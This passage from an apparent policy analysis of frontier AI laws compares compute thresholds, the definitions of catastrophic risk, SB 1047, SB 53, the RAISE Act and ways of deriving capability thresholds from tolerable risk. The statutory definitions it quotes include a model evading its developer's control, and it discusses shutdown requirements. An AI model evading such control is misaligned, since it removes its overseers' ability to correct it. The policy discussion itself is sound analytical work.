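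South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the compute threshold to an enforcement decree, which sets it at 10²⁶. The law firm Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) lists two further conditions. The model must use cutting-edge technology and be likely to have widespread and significant effects on fundamental rights. All three conditions must hold, so a developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold could still dispute whether the rule applies. The government has promised a grace period of at least a year, during which it will open investigations only in very exceptional cases, such as those involving loss of life.

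### What counts as a catastrophic risk?

The three state laws all define catastrophic risk, and their definitions match almost word for word. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

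- gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

In their definitions of catastrophic risk, California, Illinois and New York do not count a fall in share prices as damage to property. California's whistleblower protections use a separate version of the definition that refers to "foundation models" instead of "frontier models". They therefore also protect an employee of a frontier developer who reports a catastrophic risk from one of its smaller models.

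The definition sets a severity limit but no numerical probability, and a risk threshold of the kind Koessler and colleagues describe needs both. The phrase "foreseeable and material" leaves the likelihood to judgement, so two companies could reasonably disagree about whether an annual chance of one in 10,000 is material. In the terms of the earlier table, the definition combines a rule for severity with a standard for likelihood.

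Its wording also leaves out some large harms. Suppose a criminal group closely directs a model through every step of an attack on a power grid and causes $2 billion in damage. On a literal reading, this is not a catastrophic risk, even though the damage is twice the limit, because the model acted under human oversight, used no weapon on the list and stayed under its user's control. The single-incident requirement also excludes a thousand smaller frauds that together cost $2 billion.

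The definition excludes information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form, but only if it comes from a source other than a foundation model. A developer therefore cannot defend a dangerous answer by showing that a competitor's chatbot gives it too, which prevents companies from lowering the standard together by each citing the others' models. This approach is closer to OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline than to Meta's test of whether a model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe.

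The EU's definition of systemic risk is much broader and has no numbers. It covers significant effects on the EU market that arise from a model's reach, or from actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, if the effects can spread at scale. South Korea's condition about fundamental rights also has little to do with casualty counts. EU or South Korean law could therefore require a developer to assess a risk that California law does not count as catastrophic.

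### The state decides who is covered, and the company sets the bar

The state laws require a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk, and capability thresholds are one of the topics it must cover. The framework must describe how the developer approaches "defining and assessing thresholds" for deciding whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. It must also describe how the developer applies mitigations based on those assessments, and how the developer reviews the assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. New York requires the developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" these matters, while California and Illinois require a description of how it "approaches" them.

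None of the three laws states where a threshold must be or how strict the mitigation should be. One developer could set its threshold at significant help to an undergraduate, and another at enough help to replace a specialist team. Both could comply, as long as each published its choice and kept to it. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* complained that no law requires a developer's practices to be adequate, which is a fair criticism of the state laws. The legislative findings in SB 53 express an intention that developers take "due care", but they impose no duty.

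Still, a state's attorney general can now sue a large developer that ignores a threshold in its own published framework, which nobody could do when the policy was voluntary. The civil penalty for failing to comply with the framework is up to $1 million per violation in California. In New York and Illinois, the limit rises to $3 million for later violations. These sums are small for such companies, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of the revenue at which a developer counts as large.

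A company may also change its threshold. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework with a justification, so the public may learn of a weaker threshold only after the company has adopted it. The law does not let an agency reject the justification. A company under commercial pressure has an incentive to commit to less from the start, because a vague threshold is harder to violate than a precise one. Compulsory publication partly counteracts this by letting outsiders compare frameworks, the benefit Christiano expected from specific published policies.

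Illinois's auditors will add a check on whether developers comply, but not on whether their frameworks are adequate. An auditor must have no financial interest in the developer and must have access to unredacted documents. The auditor reports on whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework requirements. An auditor who finds that a developer skipped a test required by its framework must describe the deviation, but may have no deviation to report if the framework contains no serious test.

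The EU's AI Act goes further by directly obliging providers of models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) describes one way to do this, and providers can rely on it to demonstrate compliance. Signatories define risk tiers for each systemic risk they identify. The tiers must be measurable, refer to model capabilities, and include at least one that the model has not yet reached. Signatories also allow a safety margin, and proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The company still chooses the tiers, but the Commission can enforce its legal duty to mitigate risk, whereas California's attorney general can only hold the company to what it has written itself.

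### Why lawmakers count operations

The review criteria in SB 53 suggest why California's legislature chose a compute threshold. Each year, the state's Department of Technology must review the law's definitions and consider whether a developer can tell before training or deployment that it is covered, how complicated that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute does well on the first two criteria because a developer can compare a single number with the legal limit before training starts, whereas it can test for a capability only once the model has acquired it.

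The European threshold was also meant to cover a small group of models. The European Commission's 2024 question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, says it was chosen to capture the most advanced ones, which a handful of companies were developing at the time. The Commission estimated that training a model with 10²⁵ operations cost tens of millions of euros. Recital 111 of the Act calls the threshold initial and says the Commission should adjust it over time and supplement it with capability benchmarks.

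Outside verification is harder than the other two criteria suggest. An operation is easy to define, but outsiders who want to count operations have to rely on estimates or on the developer. The largest developers often own or control their data centres, so no rental company can check their usage, and many do not publish their totals. Asia Business Daily reported in September 2025, in an article on South Korea's draft decree, that no Korean or foreign model yet met the 10²⁶ standard, although Epoch AI, a research institute that estimates the compute behind published models, had already put xAI's Grok 3 above that figure.

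### How the count goes wrong

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year, because chips improve and companies spend more on training. In *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), Epoch AI projected that the number of notable models above 10²⁶ operations would grow from about ten in 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecasts between 103 and 306 models above the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. A threshold meant for a handful of companies would then cover many models well behind the frontier.

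Models below the compute threshold can also have dangerous abilities. Suppose that better methods halve the compute needed for a given ability each year. If the first model to give useful weapons advice takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations to train, another developer could match it two years later with 10²⁶. California's law covers only models trained with a total of more than 10²⁶ operations, so it would not cover the second model, even though that model's advice would be just as dangerous.

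Distillation can shorten the delay. A developer with access to a leading model's output can train a smaller model to imitate it, and the compute used to train the original does not clearly count towards the copy's total. Technology's Legal Edge reports that, under the European guidelines, a smaller variant counts as a general-purpose model if the larger model behind it did. This solves only part of the problem, because the rule concerns the Act's basic category and not directly the class with systemic risk. New York's law had a clause on distilled models, but the amendment that brought the law closer to California's removed it.

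Using more compute when a model runs raises its ability without adding to its training total, as it did with o1. A developer could release a model that the law doesn't cover, and users could later improve its performance by running many copies and picking the best answer. Changing the training threshold can't fix this, because it doesn't count compute used after training.

Covering too many models and missing dangerous ones have very different consequences. Under SB 53, a developer covered unnecessarily has to publish some information and report incidents, and it needs no framework if its revenue is below $500 million. A missed model is subject to none of the law's duties. When duties are this light, it makes sense to accept some unnecessary coverage and set the threshold lower than if crossing it required a halt. Yet California's threshold is ten times the EU's, and its duties are lighter.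 The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies, and it acknowledged in the findings that models behind the frontier may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time".

### Would it be better to regulate companies?

Ball and Ramakrishnan's proposal for entity-based regulation would regulate developers rather than particular models. The state laws adopt only part of this. Their revenue test applies only to developers that have already met the compute test, so it avoids the problem that Bommasani and colleagues saw in size measures, which can cover large firms from other industries. For example, a supermarket chain with $50 billion in revenue has no obligations under these laws unless it trains a frontier model.

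But the resulting framework "applies to the large frontier developer's frontier models", so it need not address a small reasoning model that a covered company builds with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A fully entity-based law would cover the company's conduct with all its models, including how it secures them and uses them in its own research. That would solve much of the problem that distillation and computing at the time of use create for compute thresholds, at least for the big developers, which are also best placed to distil their own leading models.

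Revenue is a weaker measure for this purpose than the research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggested. A laboratory that raises $5 billion from investors and sells nothing could train the most capable model in the world without becoming a large frontier developer. It would have to publish the basic release report if it released anything, but it would not have to publish a framework or thresholds. New York's original test, which looked at money spent on compute, would have covered it. Revenue measures success in selling AI, which can come years after the ability to build something dangerous, though it is easier to check in a company's accounts.

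A trigger based on company size does not cover a small company with a dangerous model. A law could combine an entity trigger for large developers with a power to designate individual models, as the EU can under Annex XIII. The agency would need staff who could recognise a dangerous model, and it would often learn of one only after release. If the developer had published the weights, designation would come too late to prevent copying.

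### Should the threshold follow the frontier?

Another remedy is to define covered models relative to the current leading models. Kumar and Manning considered a rule that covers every model whose training compute is within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that this rule would capture 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, while a fixed threshold would capture a growing number. Regulators with limited staff might prefer the steadier workload.

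A moving threshold provides less of the certainty that made compute attractive. If the largest run so far used 10²⁷ operations, a developer planning one of 2 × 10²⁶ would be covered. If a competitor then announced a run of 5 × 10²⁷, the threshold would rise to 5 × 10²⁶, and the same developer might be free of the duty before it had finished training. The developer might not know where the threshold was, since competitors keep their totals secret. A regulator could solve this by publishing a figure once a year, but it would need confidential reports from every large developer to calculate it.

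A relative compute threshold also shares a weakness with the EU's relative definition of capabilities, because it moves with the leading models rather than with the level of danger. It helps identify companies doing something new, whose models may have abilities that nobody has studied yet, but an absolute trigger is also needed for known hazards.

### Who may change the number?

Recital 111 anticipated that the European figure would become outdated, and Article 51 requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The Commission does so through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that lets it change non-essential parts of a law without a full legislative procedure. It can add benchmarks and indicators in the same way. The European Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act by objecting within three months, a period they can extend by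 another three. Either can also revoke the Commission's power to adopt these acts. By late July 2026, the Commission had not changed the figure.

In California, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions, and the legislature must pass an amendment to adopt them. The department must report by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, and should align the definitions with any federal definition as far as the law's purpose allows. In New York, an office in the Department of Financial Services can make rules to implement the act and may require additional reporting. The act does not expressly let it change the figure of 10²⁶, however, and a regulation ordinarily cannot override a number fixed by statute. The office will instead recommend updates in annual reports from 2028, and Illinois's emergency management agency will do the same from 2029. South Korea's government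 has more freedom because the number is in a decree that it can amend without the legislature.

An American federal law could delegate more power to an agency, but the Institute for Law & AI warns that definitions could still be hard to update quickly. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule and consider comments, which takes months or years. Courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes in 2024, and under the major questions doctrine they expect clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic and political significance. An agency that stretched a vague definition to cover a new kind of model would be vulnerable in court. Congress could reduce this risk by stating explicitly that the agency may change the figure, and on what grounds.

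To keep the law focused on a few leading companies, an agency would have to raise the compute threshold as training budgets grow. To keep covering models with a given dangerous ability, it would have to lower the threshold as algorithms improve. Article 51 requires the threshold to reflect "the state of the art", which is compatible with either change, and lists algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons for a change without specifying its direction. California's instructions are clearer, because the department must keep the definition at "the frontier of artificial intelligence development", which suggests a higher threshold. If the department follows these instructions, SB 53 will over time stop covering models as capable as those it covered when it was passed.

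## Which proposals have legislatures accepted and rejected?

California and New York both settled on a numerical threshold with light duties after a heavier version met opposition. Their bills are therefore a rough test of whether governments adopt a clear, risk-based criterion more readily than a vague standard.

### A clear trigger with a vague duty

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations if the computing cost more than $100 million at market prices. It also covered any model made by fine-tuning such a model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and cost more than $10 million.

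The duties were heavier and much less definite. Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy under its control, and write a safety and security protocol. Before releasing the model or putting it to practical use, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing or enabling a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The developer also had to take reasonable care to put appropriate safeguards in place, and could not release or use the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained.

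That prohibition set a risk threshold, but the bill didn't specify how likely a harm had to be for the risk to be unreasonable, or how many deaths counted as mass casualties.

The legislature listed factors a court could consider when deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care: the quality of its protocol, how faithfully the developer had followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies with similarly powerful models. The protocol also had to state its requirements objectively enough for an outsider to check compliance. Each developer would have written its own rules, and a court could later have judged whether they were good enough. SB 53 still has developers write their own rules but drops the court's judgment of whether those rules are good enough.

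For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the bill allowed penalties of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or 30 percent for a repeat violation. For a model that barely met the bill's threshold, the maximum penalties would have been about $10 million and $30 million. The bill also required annual independent audits and made companies that rent out large computing clusters check what their customers were training.

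Michigan Public (2024) reported that legislators passed the bill "overwhelmingly". The obstacle was the governor.

### What the governor objected to

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Governor Gavin Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and that a law for California alone might well be warranted. He objected mainly to how the bill selected models. He described the debate as whether to base the threshold on the cost and number of computations or to evaluate a system's "actual risks". He warned that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so a law aimed only at the largest could give the public a "false sense of security".

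He also complained that the bill ignored whether a system was deployed in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied stringent standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. He wanted legislation informed by an empirical analysis of where AI capabilities were heading.

Newsom objected to the trigger in SB 1047, the clearest part of the bill, because he thought it measured the wrong thing. He did not complain that the requirement of reasonable care was unclear. Hubinger had wanted a criterion to be both legible and risk-based, and this trigger was legible but not based on risk.

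A capability threshold would have answered the objection about small models but not the one about deployment, because it too applies to a model regardless of how it is used. The deployment objection is weak for weapons advice, however, because a model that can guide an amateur through making a pathogen is no safer if its developer sells it for writing emails.

The text of SB 1047 supports Newsom's objection about small models. The bill required a state agency to update the compute thresholds every year by regulation, but it fixed the $100 million minimum training cost in statute, adjusted only for inflation. The agency therefore could not have covered a dangerous model that cost less than that to train, however far it lowered the compute threshold.

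### SB 53 kept the size test and lightened the duties

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, although its tests of compute and revenue were open to the same objection. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis prepared for legislators, reprints a letter from opponents of the bill, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups. They asked for a law that would "focus on model risk, not developer size". They cited the warning about measures of company size in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom had asked experts to write after the veto, but the final law kept the revenue test.

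Newsom's two decisions are easier to reconcile if he was willing to accept a crude size-based trigger for publication and reporting but not for a legal duty to prevent harm. If the trigger itself had been decisive, he should have vetoed SB 53 too. Newsom (2025), in *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message*, credited the experts' report with providing a roadmap and did not raise size again. SB 53 partly addressed his earlier complaint, because the Department of Technology's annual recommendations may include definitions based on capabilities.

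The committee's analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor". The Senate had approved an earlier version by 37 votes to none, and the committee itself had passed the bill 10–0. Legislators then narrowed it further to meet opponents' concerns. Among other changes, they:

- dropped independent audits, which would have started in 2030;
- raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million;
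- cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million;
- removed the attorney general's power to adjust by regulation which developers the law covered;
- folded a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk.

Some of the amendments made the bill clearer by tightening definitions and listing exemptions. Lower penalties and fewer audits only made it less demanding. The removal of the separate definition of dangerous capabilities matters more for the adoption argument, because a legislature that wanted to set a capability threshold by statute would first need to define such capabilities, and the final bill left that task to the companies.

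Anthropic supported SB 53, which regulates it. In its letter, the company preferred disclosure to the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill, SB 1047, and wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. "Prescriptive" is a poor description of SB 1047's duty of reasonable care, but Anthropic may have meant the bill's more specific requirements, such as the ability to shut a model down.

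The trade groups did ask for more clarity on one point, the whistleblower protections. They considered the wording too subjective and called for a "brightline threshold" for the activity covered. Companies evidently value clear limits that would narrow their obligations. However, in the same letter the groups also complained about the size of the penalties, asked for at least 60 days to correct violations, and sought broader protection for trade secrets. Nothing in the letter suggests that they would have accepted a heavy obligation in exchange for a clear threshold.

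### New York's complaint about specificity

The best evidence for the adoption argument is New York Governor Kathy Hochul's response to the RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in June 2025. *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025) quotes her message that the bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity". She signed it that December only after legislators had agreed to amend it.

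*New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, compares the original and amended versions of New York's act. The original prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if this would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", which closely resembles the prohibition in SB 1047. The amended version has no such prohibition. The removal of this vague duty after a governor complained of vagueness is what one would expect if the adoption argument is right.

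Hochul and the legislature removed the prohibition, although they could have made it specific, for example by listing the abilities that would make a model too dangerous to deploy without certain safeguards. Cooley also reports that the state dropped the annual audit and the section protecting whistleblowers, and cut the maximum penalties to a tenth of their original size, which leaves a limit of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for any later one. None of these changes made the law more specific.

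The amendments made New York's act stricter in a few respects. The original defined a critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, whereas the amended version sets the threshold for a catastrophic risk at more than 50. Legislators also added a 24-hour deadline for reporting incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and gave the regulator broad powers to make rules. The lower casualty threshold came from California's law, so New York copied that law where it was stricter than the original act as well as where it was more lenient.

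City & State (2025) reported that Hochul had opened the negotiations with a text almost identical to SB 53, which California had changed significantly at the request of AI developers. Tech:NYC (2025), an industry group, welcomed the result for creating "clearer expectations for companies operating across state lines". This benefit comes from having the same law in two states, so companies would get some of it even if that law were vague.

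New York also had a reason to avoid an unusual law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act a week after President Trump issued an executive order aimed at overriding state AI laws, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). The state Senate approved the amendments 58 to 1, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026).

Governor Newsom objected that SB 1047 measured size instead of risk, and Governor Hochul objected that the RAISE Act was not specific enough. Both then signed weaker, nearly identical laws that did not base their triggers on risk and left companies to supply most of the specifics.

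### Illinois kept the audit

Illinois accepted a somewhat heavier duty in SB 315, which requires the annual independent audit that the other two states dropped. The three laws use nearly the same criterion, so the criterion's clarity cannot explain why the audit passed in one state and failed in two. The addition is modest, but industry had fought such requirements elsewhere.

Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, uses a similar threshold to protect developers from liability. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations or at a compute cost above $100 million. A developer would not be liable for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided that it had published a safety and security protocol and met the bill's other conditions. Legislators can attach a clear threshold to almost any duty, or to protection from liability, so the threshold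 is weak evidence of how strictly a bill would regulate developers.

### What the CSIS comparison found

*Toward a Federal Framework*, written by Laura Caroli and Aalok Mehta for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, compares nine texts up to June 2026: six American state bills, the safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, the Seoul commitments, and a transparency framework that Anthropic recommended to legislators. Caroli and Mehta find that the most demanding state bills failed to gain traction, while modest approaches that "mirror industrial practice" became law.

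All nine texts include a safety framework, some form of publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. The stricter parts of SB 1047 have gained less support. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan requires developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and states have not reached a consensus on prohibiting the deployment of models that pose too great a risk. CSIS thinks this is probably due to industry opposition and concern that such provisions are too prescriptive and burdensome.

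The similar state bills are weaker evidence than the same number of independent decisions would be. CSIS notes that many of the same companies, academics and advocacy groups took part in the different processes, and that key state lawmakers coordinated their efforts. It also suggests that the final version of SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", after which New York and a pending Massachusetts bill quickly moved towards it.

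The European Union decided more independently, and its AI Act fits the adoption argument poorly. CSIS describes the Act's duties on systemic risk as broadly worded and without specific compliance measures. Legislators left the details to the Code of Practice because generative AI was so new. They therefore enacted a vague duty with a clear trigger, much the same combination that failed in California.

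SB 1047 also went further than the AI Act by requiring a shutdown capability and imposing duties on companies that supply computing power, which European legislators never considered. Experts told CSIS that even strong European supporters of AI safety would have found the Californian bill too burdensome at the time. The comparison suggests that how burdensome the duties were mattered more to the outcome than how vague they were, although EU and Californian politics differ in many other ways.

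In the US Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. CSIS reports that the draft's provisions on frontier AI follow the same core measures as the state bills. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. If Congress passed it in that form, these modest measures would apply nationwide, and states could not try stronger ones during that period.

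### Agreements and bans without a criterion

The federal government has also acted without setting any legal criterion. In April 2026 Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model because the model could find software vulnerabilities. CSIS recounts that the White House then briefly considered having the government review the most capable models before release, and that the director of the National Economic Council spoke of releasing them only after developers had proven them safe. The executive order issued in June set up a voluntary framework instead.

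An administration opposed to AI regulation began to consider reviewing models before release after a model had shown a dangerous ability, though it did not impose a binding requirement. This gives some support to Christiano's expectation that evidence of such abilities would make governments more willing to act.

In September 2026 President Trump and six technology companies signed a White House accord on "super intelligence". The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary and unenforceable, so the parties could agree to it without settling what a court would count as a breach.

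Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a far stronger measure, a ban on "superintelligence", but they too announced it without a legal criterion for what it would cover. An enforceable ban would need one, because developers have to know which models they may not build. Hubinger made the same complaint about calls for a pause.

### What comparison would isolate legibility?

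The main cases line up as follows:

| Proposal | Basis of the trigger | Main duty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 1047** | Compute and its cost | Take reasonable care; do not release or use a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Passed in 2024, then vetoed |
| **RAISE Act, original** | Compute and its cost, with a clause on distilled models | Follow a safety protocol; do not deploy a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Signed in 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it |
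| **SB 53** | Compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents | Signed in 2025 |
| **RAISE Act, amended** | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53 | Signed in 2026 |
| **SB 315** | As in SB 53 | Much as in SB 53, plus an annual audit | Enacted in 2026 |
| **EU AI Act** | High-impact capabilities, presumed from compute | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | Enacted in 2024 |

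The American bills that became law without a rewrite imposed clearer duties than the ones that failed. A developer can more easily tell whether it has published a framework than whether it has taken reasonable care. But the clearer bills were also weaker, came later, and were easier for industry to accept. Any of these differences could explain why governors signed them.

The delay probably helped, because by September 2025 the leading companies had published safety frameworks and California had its experts' report, so SB 53 could turn existing practice into law. This fits Hubinger's premise that voluntary commitments make legislation easier, and Anthropic's letter is some direct evidence for it. The evidence for the value of a legible criterion is weaker.

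No bill in the table does quite what the adoption argument recommends, which is to require specified safeguards, or a halt, once a model reaches an ability described in the statute. The passage of SB 53 shows that a legislature will adopt a clear duty to publish, which costs companies little, but not that it will adopt a clear duty to stop.

A fair comparison would vary only the clarity of the rule and keep the burden the same. Suppose a legislature considered two versions of a bill in the same session, with the same penalties and covered companies. The first would prohibit releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The second would prohibit releasing any model that could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, unless the developer had put listed safeguards in place. If the second version won more votes, or if companies dropped their opposition to it,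 its clarity would be part of the reason.

The specific prohibition might burden companies less than the other version because it covers fewer dangers, so the burdens would be hard to match. The drafters could add abilities to its list until companies expected both versions to hold back about the same number of models. Legislatures seldom produce such closely matched pairs, but researchers could show the two versions to randomly chosen groups of legislators and their staff. Their answers would be weaker evidence than votes, because they would not be lobbied over a survey.

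Existing bills might also help if the drafters of one replaced a vague prohibition with a specific one and left the penalties and coverage unchanged. Letters from companies before and after that amendment would show whether clarity had reduced their opposition. New York could have provided such a case if it had rewritten its prohibition on deployment instead of deleting it.

The reverse case would be a vague law with light consequences, such as a duty to give the public reasonable information about serious risks, backed by a fine of at most $1 million. If governors signed such a law as readily as SB 53, the light burden would better explain both signings.

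## How is a capability threshold derived from a harm?

Koessler and colleagues recommend that developers work backwards from the harm, first deciding how much risk is tolerable and then looking for the ability that would let a model push the risk above that level. The state laws on frontier AI leave large developers to choose their own capability thresholds, so a developer could instead pick an ability because it sounds dangerous.

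### From a tolerable risk to a capability

Deriving a capability threshold starts with a risk threshold, and whoever sets the risk threshold must first decide what it covers. A limit that covers more scenarios can be higher. The US space industry once had a separate limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers of a rocket launch (explosive debris, toxic release and blast). It later switched to a single limit of 100 in a million for all three, which is about the same overall. By this logic, a limit for biological attacks alone should be stricter than one for every catastrophe that AI might cause.

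A twelve-month period for counting harm would fit the business cycle, but a group might need several years to develop a biological weapon, so harm from this year's model could occur after the period ends.

Regulators in other industries have mainly set the acceptable level of risk by looking at risks that people already accept, such as driving, by copying another industry, or by weighing costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied, yet the yearly probability that regulators accept for an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the country and the industry. Koessler and colleagues suspect that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because its benefits may not be comparable to any other industry's. Maritime regulators have tried something similar, using company revenue to measure benefit to society, but revenue would miss much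 of the value of a scientific discovery.

The next step is a risk model, which maps the pathways from an AI model's abilities to the harm. In a simple one, a terrorist group thinks of a weapon, develops it and releases it, and people die. The developer estimates how much AI help would change the chance of success at each step. Nobody can map every pathway for a general-purpose technology, so Koessler and colleagues would begin with a few important scenarios.

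The developer then sets the capability threshold at the level of ability where the estimated risk passes the limit. It also uses the risk model to choose safeguards that should bring the risk back below the limit, and these apply when a model reaches the threshold.

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues thought that companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may lack access to the model or society may have strengthened its defences.

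### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that without AI, the probability of a biological attack that kills 100,000 people is 0.1 percent a year. A government decides that it will tolerate at most 0.15 percent. Half of all would-be attackers can get help from a new model, and the help multiplies their chance of success by some factor. The yearly probability is then:

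probability with AI = baseline × [1 + share of attackers helped × (factor − 1)]

Experts estimate the factor for four levels of ability:

| Level | What the model can do | Factor | Yearly probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Answer textbook questions | 1.1 | 0.105% |
| **B** | Help to fix some failed steps | 1.6 | 0.13% |
| **C** | Guide an amateur through most steps | 4 | 0.25% |
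| **D** | Guide an amateur through every step | 20 | 1.05% |

The probability reaches the ceiling when the factor is 2, which lies between Levels B and C. The capability threshold is therefore Level C, the lowest listed level that raises the risk above 0.15 percent.

The same formula gives the required strength of the safeguards. At Level C, the risk falls back to the ceiling if only a sixth of attackers get the model's help, so refusals and security must stop two-thirds of those who would otherwise get it. At Level D, they must stop about 95 percent. A developer whose safeguards meet the Level C requirement but not the Level D one may release a Level C model but must hold back a Level D model.

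If only the baseline changed, from 0.1 to 0.01 percent a year, a Level D model would raise the probability to 0.105 percent. That is below the ceiling, so none of the four levels would need safeguards. Mass-casualty biological attacks are so rare that experts could easily disagree about the baseline by a factor of ten, and in this example a difference that large determines whether there is a threshold at all.

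The threshold changes less if the government limits the increase in risk instead of total risk. In the original example, the ceiling allowed an increase of 0.05 percentage points. With that limit and the lower baseline, Level C is still acceptable because it adds 0.015 points, but Level D adds 0.095 points and becomes the threshold.

Copying a limit from another industry would instead make the threshold much stricter. If the government allowed AI to add only one in a million to the yearly probability, AI could multiply the original baseline by no more than 1.002. No test could detect a 0.2 percent improvement in an attacker's chances, so in practice the threshold would apply to any model that helped at all.

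These swings are the main reason Koessler and colleagues want risk thresholds to inform capability thresholds, alongside expert judgement and principles of safe design, but not determine them. In their view, a company might keep a threshold that is too high according to the estimates if the ability is very useful or the estimates look unreliable. That is reasonable advice for an honest company, but it gives any company an excuse to ignore an estimate it dislikes. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could check the estimates, or require companies to ask different assessors about each stage of an attack, from the idea to the release. An assessor who judges only one stage would find it harder to steer the overall estimate.

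The derivation is useful even when its numbers are poor, because anyone who thinks Level C is too strict has to say whether they reject the baseline, the factor, the share of attackers or the ceiling. The first three are questions of fact, and research might reduce the uncertainty about them. The ceiling is a judgement about how much risk people should bear.

### Karnofsky's criteria for a tripwire

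A less numerical approach is to list the properties that a good threshold should have. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, written before he joined Anthropic, proposes five for what he calls tripwire capabilities:

- **A plausible threat.** A widely deployed model with the ability, and without special safeguards, would add to the risks that society already faces.
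- **Difficult safeguards.** If a cheap measure would remove the risk, developers should take it at once, and an if-then commitment would be needless machinery.
- **Very high potential damage.** Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial likelihood of damage above $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of damage above $10 billion.
- **A guide to testing.** The description should be specific enough for somebody to design the hardest practical test of the ability.
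- **A chance of arriving soon.** He mostly considered abilities that some human experts already have, exercised through a computer.

The damage criterion comes from a cost-benefit comparison. In principle, safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the cost of delaying useful products. If "nontrivial" meant a 1 percent chance, the expected damage from a $100 billion catastrophe would be $1 billion, and safeguards that removed the whole risk would be worth up to that amount. Karnofsky gives no figure for either likelihood, so two people could apply his criterion and produce different lists.

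The same criterion excludes some dangers that seem obvious. A model might be very good at fraud, but after the first incidents banks would invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, which would limit the total damage. Society would have much less time to adapt to an epidemic.

Karnofsky introduces the "limit eval", the hardest evaluation that anyone could in principle run within a year or so. For weapons advice, a model might have to guide an amateur through a safe task as difficult as making a biological weapon. A model that passed might still lack the dangerous ability, but the developer would have no practical way to show this, and so should act as if the model had it. Limit evals are expensive, so developers would ordinarily use them as a guide for designing cheaper tests. A model that fails an easier task required by the limit eval would presumably fail the limit eval too.

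Karnofsky arrives at six candidate capabilities. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: advising a non-expert on them, and helping a state programme with moderate resources to deploy far more damaging ones. Two concern cyber operations: strengthening the cyber capabilities of a state with moderate resources, and greatly speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable new vulnerabilities. The last two are making professional persuasion far more cost-effective, and automating or greatly accelerating AI research.

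Karnofsky calls the list a sketch and expects further analysis to change it. No in-depth public study of any of these threats existed when he wrote. The companies had published even less to support their own thresholds, with no explanation of how they had arrived at them. Karnofsky does not blame them, because waiting for thorough research could have taken years while models kept improving.

### What do the companies' thresholds say?

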